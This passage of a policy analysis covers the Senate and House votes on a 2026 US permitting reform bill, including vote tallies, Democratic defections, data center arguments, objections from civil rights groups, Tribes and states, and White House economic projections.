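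The complaint is stronger against the final text than against the bill as a whole. Voters had five weeks before the election to learn about the September version, although few would have read it. The sponsors released their changes only after the election, and the Senate passed the replacement text less than two weeks later. Waiting might have produced a better deal for opponents of gas, but Trump could have vetoed it.

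### The Senate vote

The Senate's support for the bill declined at each major vote.

| Date | Question before the Senate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Whether to advance the bill to debate | 73 | 25 |
| November 16 | Whether to end debate, second vote | 70 | 27 |
| November 18 | Whether to adopt the new text | 69 | 27 |
| November 18 | Whether to end debate on the bill | 65 | 31 |
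| November 19 | Whether to pass the bill | 62 | 33 |

Johansson (2026) pointed out in *Senate Permitting Bill* that a vote to open or end debate is not a promise to support the bill. Georgia's two Democrats, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, voted to move the bill forward on November 16 and voted against it three days later. Some senators may have hoped for amendments that never came. The drop in support doesn't show how many votes the data center campaign changed, because opponents were also pressing senators about courts, endangered species and Tribal rights.

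The Associated Press counted 15 Democrats in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. The Wall Street Journal counted 14, according to Political Wire's *Senate Passes Measure to Speed Up Energy Projects* (2026). Johansson counted 15 members of the Democratic caucus, which explains the difference because the caucus includes independents. If all 15 had voted no, the bill would have failed by 47 to 48.

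Two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted no. Among possible 2028 presidential candidates, Democrats Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Amy Klobuchar voted for the bill, while Cory Booker and Mark Kelly joined Ossoff and Warnock in voting against it.

Democrats disagreed about whether the bill would help clean energy or fossil fuels more, according to *Senate Advances Permitting Overhaul But Roadblocks Loom* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026). Many opponents were also unwilling to limit judges' powers and rewrite NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, whatever the bill did for the grid.

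Some Republicans openly wanted the bill to help data centers. Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma, who used to run the pipeline company Williams and helped negotiate the bill, told the Senate that America's lead in data centers and AI would go "right out the door" if the bill failed. He also said data centers would have to pay "100 percent of all grid upgrade cost." Groetzinger presents his remarks as an admission by the bill's backers. The remarks contradict the few supporters who denied that the bill would help data centers. But Armstrong's two points are compatible, because a developer in a hurry may gladly pay for a power line that is built sooner.

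### The NAACP, Tribes and state officials

The day after the first Senate vote, the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, condemned the Senate for advancing the bill because it worried about Black communities and others who already live with more than their share of pollution. In *Bipartisan permitting bill is riddled with hollow promises*, a column in Atlanta's main newspaper, Conner and Dedmond (2026) argued that the promise of jobs didn't justify letting data centers raise electricity costs and threaten air and water.

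The NAACP's concern applies more directly to projects that need federal approval than to a gas plant on private land, because the bill doesn't loosen the plant's air permit.

Tribes objected to Mike Lee's provisions on historic preservation, which limit reviews that can protect Tribal sites. Indigenous groups urged senators at a press conference to vote against the bill, and one speaker called it "an existential threat to Indian country." On November 18, the day before the Senate passed the bill, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy committee, warned that the deal would fail without Lee's provisions.

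Seventeen state attorneys general had also raised concerns with Senate leaders, but state officials had reasons to like part of the bill. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, argued that families shouldn't pay for infrastructure that "trillion-dollar tech companies" could afford to build. The sponsors made the same argument for the transmission charge.

### The House vote

Gumm (2026) reports in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* that more than 120 legal scholars asked House leaders to amend the Senate's text significantly or vote it down. Even a modest amendment would have sent the bill back to the Senate with only a few weeks left in the session, which could have kept it from passing.

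The House passed the bill 249 to 176 on December 1, with 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent in favor, as EconoTimes reported from the House Clerk's records. Those Democrats voted against their leaders' position. If all 46 had voted no, the bill would have failed 203 to 222.

Representative Jahana Hayes, a Connecticut Democrat, said the bill could weaken environmental protections and limit legal challenges. Melanie Stansbury, a Democrat from Heinrich's state of New Mexico, had called it "a bad deal, at a bad time, that does bad things." Supporters, including the White House, said it preserved environmental safeguards.

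### What each side said afterward

Critics repeated their accusation after losing the vote. The Environmental Integrity Project's *“Permitting Reform” Bill Will Boost Pollution and Data Center Development* (2026) predicted that the bill would bring more climate pollution, data centers and gas-fired power plants.

At the signing, Trump promised the "largest investment boom in U.S. infrastructure" since the interstate highways, Portuondo reported. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presented the law mainly as a way to lower household costs.

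The president's Council of Economic Advisers projected that an average household's electricity bills would fall by $178 to $251 a year. Critics had already called Rhodium's lower estimate, $50 to $78 for 2040, too favorable to the bill.

The council also projected that the economy would eventually be 0.28% to 0.56% larger if agencies finished environmental impact statements within two years. That has been the legal limit since 2023, but the council says recent statements took an average of 4.2 years. Most of the projected gain therefore depends on whether the new law makes agencies meet the existing deadline.

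The final version kept the June 1, 2027 deadline for agencies to revise their procedures. FERC has 18 months, until June 2028, to write a rule that combines planning for power plants and transmission lines. Both deadlines fall before Trump's term ends.
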